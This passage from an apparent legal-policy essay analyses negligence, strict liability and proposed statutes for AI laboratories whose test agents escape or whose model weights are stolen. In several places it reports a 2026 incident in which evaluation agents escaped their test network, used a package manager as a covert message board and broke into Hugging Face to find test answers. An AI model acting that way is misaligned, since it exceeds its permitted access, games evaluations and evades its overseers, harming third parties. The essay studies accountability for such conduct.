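Strict liability has a corresponding weakness, which is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure. Courts can reduce a careless victim's damages, but they do not normally judge how much of an ordinary activity the victim should have done. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both sides to the right level of activity, because each side would need to bear the whole loss. The better rule therefore depends on whose activity is more important to limit. This consideration favours strict liability for laboratories, because testing autonomous attackers is not routine, unlike victims' activities such as running a cold store or keeping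 files on a server.

Shavell's point about activity levels applies to common activities as well as unusual ones. He later argued in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) that courts are wrong to limit strict liability to activities that are uncommon. If courts adopted his view, a laboratory could not avoid strict liability merely because agent testing had become common.

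### How much of the loss the laboratory must expect to pay

The comparison so far assumes that a liable laboratory pays for the whole loss. Usually it can expect to pay less, because some victims won't sue and some losses don't qualify for damages. Let *s* be the share of the loss that the laboratory expects to pay when it is liable.

Without the measure, the laboratory's expected damages are 0.02 × *s* × $1 billion a year, or $20 million × *s*. Under a negligence rule, the measure costs $8 million and removes all of this liability, so the laboratory takes it if *s* is above 40%.

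Under strict liability, the measure only reduces expected damages from $20 million × *s* to $5 million × *s*. The saving is 0.015 × *s* × $1 billion, or $15 million × *s*, which exceeds $8 million only if *s* is above about 53%. The table gives the laboratory's yearly cost of precautions and expected damages for several values of *s*.

| Share it expects to pay | Without the measure, under either rule | With the measure, under negligence | With the measure, under strict liability | Takes the measure under |
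|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $6 million | $8 million | $9.5 million | Neither rule |
| 45% | $9 million | $8 million | $10.25 million | Negligence only |
| 60% | $12 million | $8 million | $11 million | Both |
| 100% | $20 million | $8 million | $13 million | Both |

Negligence can induce care with damages that cover a smaller share of the harm, because taking the precaution both makes an accident less likely and frees the laboratory from paying for accidents that happen anyway. Under strict liability, the laboratory must pay for those accidents too. Shavell makes the general point that expected liability under negligence drops suddenly when an injurer reaches the required standard, so damages can fall somewhat short of the harm and still produce proper care. If victims can recover only part of their losses, strict liability may therefore produce less care than negligence, even though it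 sounds tougher.

But the 40% threshold assumes that a careless laboratory pays for every escape, including those the measure would not have stopped. Those escapes make up a quarter of the original risk, since 0.5 of the 2 percentage points would remain. The law's causation requirement is supposed to exclude them. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) illustrates this with an example from *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (Kahan, 1989). If a stadium's fence is 9 feet high when it should be 10, the owner should pay only for damage by balls that cross between those heights.

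If courts applied this distinction perfectly, the careless laboratory would pay only for the 1.5 percentage points of risk that the measure would have removed. Its threshold would rise to 53%, the same as under strict liability. Hand made a similar distinction in *Carroll Towing*. The missing attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, so his absence did not reduce the owner's damages for the collision. But he could have called nearby tugs with pumps in time to keep the barge afloat, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

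A court can draw that line only if it knows how the accident happened. If the logs do not show how an agent escaped, the court may have to rely on probabilities. The measure would have prevented three quarters of escapes, so more likely than not it would have prevented this one. The claimant would then win every time, and the threshold would return to 40%.

The same reasoning can also remove the incentive. Suppose a different measure costs $1 million a year and saves an average of $8 million a year by cutting the chance of an escape from 2% to 1.2%. The measure is worth taking, but it would have prevented only 40% of escapes, so a claimant who knows nothing more about the cause would lose every time. Shavell describes this as a general problem with an all-or-nothing test of causation. Courts have sometimes awarded damages in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the harm.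 If they did so here, the careless laboratory would pay 40% of each loss, or $8 million a year on average, the same amount the measure would save.

Hylton (2015), in *Causation and Care in Tort Law*, likewise finds that negligence liability can produce too much care or too little once the Hand test includes causation. Tabbach, in *Causation and Incentives to Choose Levels of Care and Activity*, finds that the causation requirement makes no difference under perfect conditions. The same is true in the $8 million example, where the laboratory takes the measure with or without the requirement if it expects to pay for all the harm for which it is liable.

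### What has to be true for this to work

The argument assumes that victims can trace the harm to the laboratory, the law lets them recover all their losses, the laboratory can pay, courts judge care correctly, and managers respond to distant risks. Shortfalls in the first three multiply to reduce *s*, the share of the harm the laboratory expects to pay for. If victims can trace 70% of the losses to the laboratory, the law allows damages for 80% of those, and the laboratory can pay 90% of what it owes, it expects to pay for only about 50% of the harm. That is enough to make the $8 million measure worthwhile for the laboratory under the simplest version of negligence, but not under strict liability.

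Victims also have to find it worthwhile to sue. Shavell gives the example of an accident that costs its victim $100, where a lawsuit would cost $200. A $1 precaution would reduce the probability of the accident from certainty to 1%. The victim won't sue, so the injurer doesn't take the precaution. If the injurer knew that the victim would sue, he would take it, and the average total cost of the precaution, accidents and lawsuits would be $4. The victim has no reason to count this benefit, because the accident has already happened. Similarly, if an escape costs forty organisations $20,000 each, a credible threat to sue could prevent the next one, but no single organisation gains enough to make the threat.

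Delay can weaken the incentive too. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that final judgments often come years or decades after a claim. If a laboratory discounts future payments by 10% a year, it values a payment due in ten years at 39% of the same sum paid today. Interest on the award may make up some of the difference. The laboratory's own legal bills add to the incentive, since it has to pay them even if it wins.

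#### Courts that misjudge care

A negligence rule quickly loses its advantage over strict liability if courts make mistakes. Suppose victims prove negligence only 60% of the time when the laboratory leaves out the $8 million measure, and courts wrongly find the laboratory negligent 10% of the time when it takes the measure. Its expected damages would be $12 million × *s* without the measure and $0.5 million × *s* with it. It would take the measure only if *s* were above about 70%, compared with 53% under strict liability.

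Errors of this size seem plausible in a dispute about how to isolate an AI agent. Van der Merwe and colleagues say judges and juries may lack the technical knowledge to decide such questions, and that independent experts may be hard to find because leading researchers often have close ties to the companies. Courts can also set the wrong standard. If laboratories know courts will accept a weaker measure, negligence law gives them no reason to adopt a better one. If they can't tell what courts will accept, Shavell's analysis suggests they may take excessive care to avoid being wrongly held liable.

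A laboratory might also try to look careful instead of becoming careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence liability could discourage companies from investigating or documenting their models' risks, because the records might help a claimant. A laboratory that never measures how often its agents probe the edge of a test network has less evidence to hand over, but it knows less about how to contain them. Strict liability weakens this incentive because the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Weil adds that this also makes strict liability easier for courts to apply.

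#### Managers and distant risks

Even a laboratory that would have to pay for all the damage from an escape may not act on a small yearly risk. If the chance of an escape is 2% each year, a manager who stays for four years has about a 92% chance of never seeing one. The measure's $8 million cost comes out of the budget every year. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's results could leave the measure out, and that decision will probably look right because an escape that year is unlikely.

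Overconfidence has a similar effect. A laboratory that believes the yearly chance is 0.5% when it is really 2% expects at most $5 million in damages, so it will not spend $8 million to avoid them. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the value of something wins the auction. The companies that develop models most eagerly may be those that most underestimate the danger. Weil accepts that this is a problem and suggests compulsory insurance, partly because an insurer is likely to be more cautious and the laboratory would have to pay regular premiums for a remote risk.

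### Could liability stop useful research?

In the example, only the laboratory benefited from its tests, but real research on dangerous models often helps other people. A team that trains a model to hide a harmful behaviour and then publishes a way to detect it may help every developer while earning little itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that liability could discourage AI developers from activities that are expected to do the public more good than harm, and that strict liability is more likely to do this than negligence liability is.

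Suppose the year of testing is still worth $10 million to the laboratory, and also gives other people $4 million in benefits by helping them repair their software. The total benefit is $14 million and the total cost is $13 million, so the tests should go ahead. Under strict liability, the laboratory compares its own $10 million with the $13 million cost and cancels the tests. Under negligence, it compares $10 million with $8 million and goes ahead.

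However, the laboratory would also continue its research under negligence if the public benefit were zero, because victims must bear the $5 million in expected harm themselves. This is in effect a subsidy to the laboratory, and American courts will probably leave it in place for now. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

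Weil would rather pay for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still charge laboratories for the harm. With a $4 million grant, the tests in the example would be worth $14 million to the laboratory, which covers their full $13 million cost. He calls excusing developers from paying for some of the risk a poorly targeted subsidy, and the example supports this. A complete exemption from liability would be worth $5 million a year to a laboratory that takes the containment measure and $20 million to one that doesn't, so the more dangerous laboratory would get four times as much help for the same research.

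Weil also argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will keep investing even when they have to pay for the harm it causes. This is more convincing for commercial models than for safety research. A company facing a large liability bill could stop studying deliberately misbehaving models and keep selling its ordinary ones, and a university laboratory may have no product to sell. The case for full liability is therefore stronger if grants for safety research exist and funders can tell which projects have large public benefits.

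Even under strict liability, a laboratory would have a reason to keep testing if it would also have to pay for releasing a dangerous model that it had not tested, because testing could then save it money. But harm from a released model may be harder to trace than harm from an agent that escapes from a test, so liability could discourage testing more than it discourages careless release.

A government could also tax dangerous tests an amount equal to their expected harm. Shavell shows that a negligence rule combined with a tax on the injurer's activity can produce both proper care and the right amount of activity. In the example, the laboratory would pay $8 million for the measure and $5 million in tax, the same $13 million cost as under strict liability. Because the tax would be a certain yearly bill, managers would find it easier to take seriously than a small chance of owing $1 billion.

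The tax would be difficult to set. Weil argues that the risk added by a particular action of an AI laboratory is much harder to measure than the risk added by a ton of carbon dioxide, which is fairly clear. Under strict liability, a court only has to value the harm after it has happened. A simple tax on each agent run with safeguards disabled would be easier to collect, but a laboratory would pay as much for a carefully isolated run as for a reckless one. The revenue could fund research grants, but people harmed by an escape would still need another source of compensation.

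## What counts as negligent containment

A court applying the Hand test literally would need to know what a precaution costs and how much expected harm it prevents. Nobody has reliable figures for an escaped agent or a stolen model, so judges will reason largely from older accidents, other laboratories' practices, and the defendant's own promises.

### Duty to strangers and to a thief's victims

A laboratory's duty to strangers is harder to establish when someone else's wrongdoing led to the harm. Courts generally do not require people to protect strangers from others' crimes, but they make exceptions for defendants who were in charge of the wrongdoer or left something dangerous within easy reach.

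In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), seven young offenders on a working trip to an island escaped at night and damaged a yacht, allegedly because the officers supervising them had gone to bed. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, since they controlled the boys and a boat was the obvious way off the island. A laboratory has much more control over an agent under test, because it chooses the agent's task, tools and network and can switch it off. But the Lords had in mind owners with property near the place of escape, and distance does not limit an agent on the internet. A laboratory might therefore argue that it would owe a duty to the owner of every connected computer. That argument would be weak against Hugging Face, which was an obvious place to look for test answers.

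The closest cases on liability for a thief's later crimes involve vehicles. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver violated a local ordinance by leaving a truck in a Washington alley with the key in the ignition, and a thief ran somebody over with it. The federal appeals court held the truck's owner liable. California's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954) because the owner of an ordinary car had no reason to expect that a thief would drive it badly.

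A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court did find that the owners of a bulldozer had a duty after they left it unlocked. Young men who had been drinking started it, could not stop it and abandoned it, and it ran downhill and through a house. Bulldozers attract curious people, few people can operate them, and they do great damage when out of control. English courts have been less willing to hold owners liable. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked with the key inside, and the Court of Appeal rejected a claim over the death of a cyclist whom the thief had killed.

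The weights of a small model similar to dozens that anyone can download are like the parked car, while a highly capable cyber model with its safeguards removed is more like the bulldozer. A court should be more willing to find a duty to keep strangers away from the cyber model.

Explosives are an even better comparison, because their owners know that thieves want them. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the store liable, reasoning that it is not unusual for thieves to destroy evidence. The ruling imposed strict liability, so it does not define careless storage, but its reasoning about thieves would apply equally to negligence. By contrast, victims of the Oklahoma City bombing lost their suit in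 *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) against a maker of ammonium nitrate, the common fertiliser used in the bomb. The contrast suggests that a laboratory would face a greater risk of liability for losing a working exploit than for losing a collection of ordinary chemistry papers.

Data breaches are technically the most similar cases, but courts disagree about whether there is a duty to protect the data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), criminals stole the personal details of about 62,000 employees from a hospital group's computers. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the employer had a duty to protect the data because it had chosen to collect them and store them on an internet-connected system. Georgia's Supreme Court found no such duty in *McConnell v. Department of Labor* (2019), where a state employee had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with thousands of people's social security numbers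 to about 1,000 recipients.

Even the Pennsylvania ruling may not help a factory attacked with a stolen model. The hospital group's employees had given it their own details, but the factory has probably never dealt with the laboratory. It would then have to rely on the general duty not to endanger strangers, which is easier to invoke if the attack damages its machines than if it only loses money.

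### Breach and the evidence of reasonable care

A claimant has to identify something the laboratory should have done differently. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion held for congressional staff, leaves open whether OpenAI isolated the training environment adequately, monitored its agents and acted quickly enough once it discovered what they were doing. One speaker, Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, said the agents had turned a software package manager into a message board. A claimant would want to know whether OpenAI's monitoring covered that channel and, if it did, who read the alerts.

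Requiring a person to review everything AI agents do would be unreasonable. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents now act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A court could still find a laboratory careless for running 1,200 agents at once if the laboratory could properly monitor only 100.

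#### Industry custom

Evidence of what other laboratories do can help either side. If every competitor runs such tests on a separate network, a laboratory that doesn't will struggle to call the precaution impractical. If none of them does, the laboratory can say that it followed normal practice, but that isn't a complete defence. Justice Holmes wrote in 1903 that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that the standard is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it. Custom among AI laboratories should probably carry less weight than custom in an old trade, because only a handful of companies do this work, their practices are a few years old, and they all save money if the standard stays low.

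#### Security levels for model weights

A published standard can show a court what better protection would have looked like. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the best-known standard for model weights, defines five security levels by the attackers a laboratory should be able to stop. Level one covers amateurs, level two covers professional hackers looking for an easy target, and level three covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level four covers the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies, and level five covers their highest-priority operations.

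Companies and regulators have since built on this approach. Google DeepMind matched the security recommendations in its 2025 safety framework to RAND's levels. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its most capable models, mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. In its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, the European Union asks companies to say which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

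The levels would help a claimant most if a weak attacker got in. If a laboratory claims level three and a lone hacker copies its weights with an old password, the laboratory evidently fell short of that level. If a foreign intelligence service copies them, the claimant has to argue that level three was too low for this model and that level four was achievable at a reasonable cost. That is much harder to argue when the leading companies are reportedly at about level three.

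RAND's levels measure how hard it is to steal weights. They are a poor guide to whether an agent can get out of a test, so a laboratory could reach level four and still be careless about its test network. No equally well-known scale exists for escapes, so the claimant would have to rely on experts and general computer-security practice.

#### A laboratory's own safety framework

Most large laboratories publish a framework describing the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. American courts are cautious about treating a company's breach of its own rules as negligence. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge let the jury treat the store's manual as evidence of what the store thought ordinary care required. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may ask more of its staff than the law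 does and that courts should not discourage this.

A laboratory's framework can still be damaging evidence against it. If the framework requires an isolated network for any model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, the laboratory can hardly claim later that it could not have foreseen the danger or afforded the network. Cautious lawyers may therefore make the next version vaguer.

California limits that response for the largest developers, who must publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer doesn't follow its framework. But the statute addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The known losses at Hugging Face are far below those thresholds.

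### How much the laboratory must foresee

In a negligence claim, foreseeability helps determine whether the laboratory should have taken a precaution. It also limits the kinds of harm that a careless laboratory must pay for.

The defendant normally has to foresee the kind of harm but not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children. A year later, the Court of Appeal rejected a claim in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, where a cover slid into a vat of hot liquid and set off a chemical reaction that nobody knew about, making the liquid erupt. Both victims suffered burns, so the outcome can depend heavily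 on how broadly a court describes the harm.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) applies English law to the Hugging Face break-in, as if both companies were English. It suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if the flaw in its internal software was not reasonably evident. OpenAI also seems to have underestimated its models' abilities, so the agents' joint attack may not have been foreseeable either.

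This seems too generous to OpenAI about the kind of harm. The company was measuring how well its models could break into software, with the usual safeguards off. Unauthorised access to a computer is the most obvious harm such a test could cause. OpenAI did not need to predict which service the agents would exploit or that they would look for the answers at Hugging Face.

The blog's argument about breach is stronger, since OpenAI could not repair a flaw it had no way of finding. A claimant would reply that all complex software has unknown flaws, so a reasonable laboratory doesn't rely on one barrier. It might add a second barrier, or an alarm that stops the test as soon as an agent reaches the internet. The claimant would then need to prove that one of these would have prevented the break-in.

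According to the blog, publicity about a first escape may make later ones foreseeable, or careless, whatever a court would decide about the first. For example, suppose a laboratory reasonably believes that its tests carry a 0.2% yearly chance of an escape that would cause $1 billion in harm. A measure that removes three quarters of the risk would save an average of $1.5 million a year, so the laboratory may decline to pay $8 million for it. If an escape elsewhere shows that the chance is about 2%, the same measure would save $15 million a year, and leaving it out becomes negligent.

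*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who thinks a company could now meet the knowledge requirement in the hacking statutes, because only the organisation with the first such incident could say it didn't know what its agents could do. That goes rather far, since knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that this one will. The argument suits negligence much better, where it is enough that the laboratory should have known. It also applies to every laboratory that can read a published incident report, including those whose own agents have never escaped.

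OpenAI may be liable even for a first escape. If its staff understood what had already gone wrong when they restarted the evaluations in July, they had been warned before the attack on Hugging Face.

If a laboratory tightens containment after an escape, American courts generally don't admit the improvements as evidence that its earlier conduct was negligent. But if the laboratory then abandons those improvements, the next claimant can show that they were feasible.

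English law might also offer a claim that does not depend on foreseeability in the same way. The blog suggests trespass to goods, which covers direct interference with someone's property. In *Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia* (2026), the High Court found Saudi Arabia liable for deliberately infecting a critic's phones with spyware, but no court has yet applied the tort to an unintended entry by software.

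### Criminals, agents and several careless parties

Even if the laboratory was careless, it may argue that a later act broke the chain of causation. In theft cases, a defendant usually can't escape liability by pointing to the event that the precaution was meant to prevent. A laboratory locks up weights because somebody may steal and misuse them. If it leaves them unprotected and somebody steals and misuses them, the crime is within the risk that made the storage careless.

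The claimant still has to show that the stolen copy made a difference. If a thief uses it to write fraudulent emails that any free model could have written just as well, the victim would probably have lost the money anyway. If the thief uses it to produce an exploit that no public model could produce, the causal link between the theft and the harm is much stronger. That link weakens as public models become more capable, so the same theft might support a claim over an attack next month but not over one in two years.

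A claimant should have an easier case when an escaped agent acts unprompted, because no independent person chose to do harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of California's ban on the autonomy defence, that courts might struggle with AI because developers cannot foresee everything it does. That difficulty remains under the ban, because OpenAI can still dispute foreseeability.

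The law professor Paul Ohm told senators that the reports on the break-in would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it proves less about liability than it seems to. An employer is automatically liable for many of its employees' wrongs, while a program's owner in a negligence case is liable only for the owner's own carelessness.

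#### Dividing the loss

Several organisations will often have been careless. Suppose a laboratory gives an outside tester a cyber model without warning it how capable the model is. The tester runs it on rented machines with too little monitoring, and the cloud host has misconfigured the network. An agent escapes and does $10 million of damage to a factory. If the escape needed all three mistakes, the law treats each as a cause, and all three organisations can be liable.

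A jury might put 50% of the fault on the laboratory, 30% on the tester and 20% on the host. Under joint and several liability, the factory can collect the full $10 million from any of them, and whoever pays can then claim the others' shares. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. If the tester is a small company that goes bankrupt, the laboratory and the host have to cover its $3 million share under the joint rule, but the factory loses that money under the several rule. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as repair costs, while Florida has largely abolished it in negligence cases.

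Joint liability matters even more for theft, since nobody may ever find the thief. If a jury puts 80% of the blame on the thief and the state uses several liability, the victim recovers only 20% of the loss from the laboratory. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* avoids this by making a defendant who failed to guard against a specific crime liable for the criminal's share too.

A jury can assign more fault to a negligent property owner than to the criminals. In 2005 a New York jury put 68% of the fault for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing on the Port Authority, which owned the building and its car park, and 32% on the bombers. New York's highest court overturned the result in 2011 because the Port Authority had governmental immunity, which a private laboratory wouldn't have.

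Contracts can shift the loss among the defendants. For example, the laboratory can make its tester promise to reimburse it, but the factory never signed that contract and can still sue the laboratory. Even more parties can be involved once an agent is on sale. Dickinson Wright lists the developer, the vendor that packages the agent, the business that deploys it and the employee who starts it running. The congressional panel thought responsibility would be harder still to establish if several parties had modified an open model.

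The factory may not know whether the laboratory, its tester or its host made the mistake. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had caused it. California's Supreme Court required the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what happened. A court might treat all three parties here the same way, because they have the logs and the factory doesn't. But *Ybarra* is an unusual decision, and courts haven't extended it very far.

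### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main liability rule for AI developers, while many legal scholars prefer another rule, usually strict liability or product liability. Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI systems, can give advice, write software or act as agents, so he thinks a flexible standard suits them better than doctrines designed for a particular kind of product or activity. Negligence also lets a court consider benefits to other people.

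This flexibility is an advantage for containment because one court might have to assess a locked server, the vetting of an outside tester and a decision to restart an evaluation. The reasonable care standard can cover all three. Considering outside benefits also protects some safety research, but it does not address Shavell's point about activity levels.

Ramakrishnan's defence is qualified, and he wants courts to change negligence law in two ways. One is to widen the duty of care so that people can recover for economic or emotional injury when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. This could matter a great deal to Hugging Face. A person who broke into its servers would owe damages for an intentional wrong, but a merely careless laboratory might avoid paying for Hugging Face's staff time if a court treated that time as pure economic loss.

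The other change would be a malfunction doctrine, which already exists in product liability. If a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly falls short of the safety that people are entitled to expect, the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Hugging Face could use the break-in itself as evidence. OpenAI could then present evidence of its precautions, and the jury could still find that it had been careful. The doctrine would be less useful after a theft, because a stolen model that follows a criminal's instructions has not necessarily malfunctioned.

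He does not think these changes would be enough. Like van der Merwe and colleagues, he worries that liability discourages developers from investigating their own models' risks, which society depends on them to do. He calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and concludes that government bodies or credible independent experts must check developers' work in advance. His view therefore only partly supports the White House officials who prefer liability to regulation.

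### Three practical objections

#### Claimants cannot see inside the laboratory

Most of the evidence of carelessness is in the laboratory's logs and messages. In an American lawsuit, the claimant can demand these through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. But the claimant first has to file a complaint with enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss, and someone who has only noticed a strange login may not have them. Government investigations can help. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents. However, victims don't automatically get those documents.

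The European Union has gone further in its revised product liability directive, which covers software put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant with a plausible case can get relevant evidence from the defendant, and a court can presume that the product was defective if the defendant withholds that evidence or the product obviously malfunctioned. As UK Human Rights Blog notes, the directive doesn't protect businesses, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. A model still in internal testing may not count as on the market or in service, so the directive may not cover it either. The European Commission had proposed similar rules for AI harm generally, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

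Disclosure answers the objection only if the laboratory kept records. Courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but this penalty does little about a company that never logged its agents' actions. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help here, because a laboratory with no records would have little evidence to rebut the claim.

#### Juries cannot judge novel precautions

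Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, objects that judges and juries who are not experts set the standard, and only after somebody has been hurt. It sympathises with the juror who must decide whether a company chose reasonable safeguards ten years earlier. By then, laboratories may learn very little from the decision about what to do next.

Juries usually rely on expert witnesses in technical cases, such as those about surgery or aircraft, and a judge can appoint a neutral expert if the parties' own experts are too partisan. Neutral experts are harder to find for AI because few researchers are independent of the laboratories, though METR's report on the break-in shows that detailed outside analysis is possible.

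Many containment failures will also be less novel than the models involved. Fathom itself lists the usual complaints in data-breach cases, such as missing firewalls, poor encryption and known weaknesses that the company ignored. Jurors can understand an exposed password or a test that somebody restarted too soon. The objection is much stronger when the parties dispute whether a new method of monitoring an agent's reasoning was good enough. Expert testimony also does not solve the problem of delay, because it cannot make a verdict arrive sooner.

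#### A careless industry can excuse itself

If every laboratory has weak containment, each can argue that it followed common practice. The rule that custom is not conclusive addresses this situation, as the tugboat case shows. But the missing precaution in that case was a cheap radio that plainly worked. A claimant against a laboratory has to identify an equally convincing precaution, state its cost and show that it would have prevented the escape or theft. Published security levels make this easier for model weights. The incident reports of 2026 may eventually make it easier for agents, because they describe which barriers failed.

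Custom will probably keep more influence in practice than in theory, because jurors who don't already know what a safe test looks like may well start from what everyone else was doing.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

A statute could spare claimants some of these arguments by requiring safeguards directly. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is a poor fit for the recent escapes because it requires intent. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to bring charges over the escapes under the existing Act.

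The bill covers the people who run agents and the people who build them. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, says operators would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is an odd standard to apply to software. Hawley's own description in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* makes more sense, because it holds users liable when they deploy agents recklessly.

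Under the proposal, developers would face civil and criminal liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. "Had reason to know" is close to the ordinary negligence standard and goes further than Hawley's earlier talk of reckless design. It is also the most useful part of the proposal for containment, because a laboratory that builds an obviously capable agent and avoids testing it could still be liable. If only actual knowledge counted, the laboratory could protect itself by never testing what its agents can do.

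A laboratory that tests its own agent would be both developer and operator. If it hired an outside tester, the tester would presumably be the operator, and each could be liable for its own part.

| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Runs an agent that causes hacking damage or loss | Fails to provide reasonable safeguards against hacking |
| Mental state | Knows that it is running the agent, and is reckless about the damage | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
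| Example | A contractor ignores alarms during a test | A laboratory builds a capable agent without adequate isolation |

Criminal liability is more controversial. Murphy says the heads of large AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly or "face prison time". Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness, and speakers at the congressional panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. A court might therefore interpret the developer's offence narrowly, even if it interpreted the civil duty broadly.

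The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offences by operators and developers. That would help when the direct victim prefers not to sue, as Hugging Face did.

The bill would leave important parts of containment to ordinary negligence law. It deals with hacking by agents, so it would apparently not help someone harmed by a leaked file about pathogens. It also relies on the word "reasonable", so courts would still look at custom, published standards and company frameworks to decide what a safeguard should be. It would at least give claimants a clear duty to rely on. In many states, breaking a safety statute can establish breach in an ordinary negligence suit, as violating an ordinance about ignition keys did in *Ross v. Hartman*.

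Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill. Congress had not passed it by 18 November, when Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it among the proposals likely to occupy the next Congress, along with the CLAIM Act, a House proposal that would also let people sue over hacking by agents. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It has support from both parties, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and the law firm thinks divided government makes the fate of any AI bill uncertain.

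## Liability without proof of negligence

Under negligence law, a laboratory that took reasonable care is not liable if its agent escapes. Courts hold some defendants liable even if they took reasonable care, under a different rule that began with a case about a flooded coal mine in Lancashire.

### Rylands v Fletcher and its limits

Around 1860 the mill owner John Rylands hired an engineer and contractors to build a reservoir for his cotton mill. They found five old mineshafts in its bed but did not realise that the shafts were poorly filled or that they joined tunnels leading to Thomas Fletcher's colliery. Water went down the shafts and flooded the colliery. Rylands had not been careless himself, and the law did not hold him liable for the carelessness of independent contractors, so an ordinary negligence claim against him would have failed.

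Fletcher won anyway. Justice Colin Blackburn held in 1866 that whoever brings onto his land and keeps there "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his peril. The House of Lords agreed in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), though Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. Fletcher may have been helped by public memory of two burst municipal reservoirs, one of which killed 238 people in 1864, according to UK Human Rights Blog, which draws on the legal historian Brian Simpson. A disaster caused by an escaped agent might make today's judges similarly willing to impose liability without proof of carelessness.

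Blackburn's words fit an escaped agent well, but later cases narrowed the rule. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent that a tannery had spilled over many years seeped into the ground and reached a borehole 1.3 miles away. The water company had to develop a new source and sued for about £1 million. The House of Lords rejected the claim because nobody in the tannery's position could have foreseen, when the spills happened, that they would contaminate the water supply. The claimant must therefore show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. This would be easy to show if an agent escaped from a hacking test.

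*Transco v Stockport* (2003) narrowed the rule further. A council's water pipe leaked unnoticed beneath a block of flats, and the water washed away an embankment that supported a gas main. The gas company spent about £94,000 on repairs and could not recover it, because piping water to flats is an ordinary use of land. Lord Bingham limited the rule to people who keep something they ought to recognise as exceptionally dangerous if it escapes, and whose use of their land is extraordinary for its time and place. Keeping a capable hacking agent with its safeguards off might well meet both conditions.

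The more serious obstacle is that the House of Lords has treated the *Rylands* rule as part of private nuisance, the tort that protects land. A claimant needs an interest in the affected land and cannot recover for personal injury. The auctioneers in *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), who lost business after a cattle virus allegedly escaped, failed under *Rylands* because they had no such interest. A claim over Hugging Face's stolen credentials would face the same obstacle, because credentials are not an interest in land.

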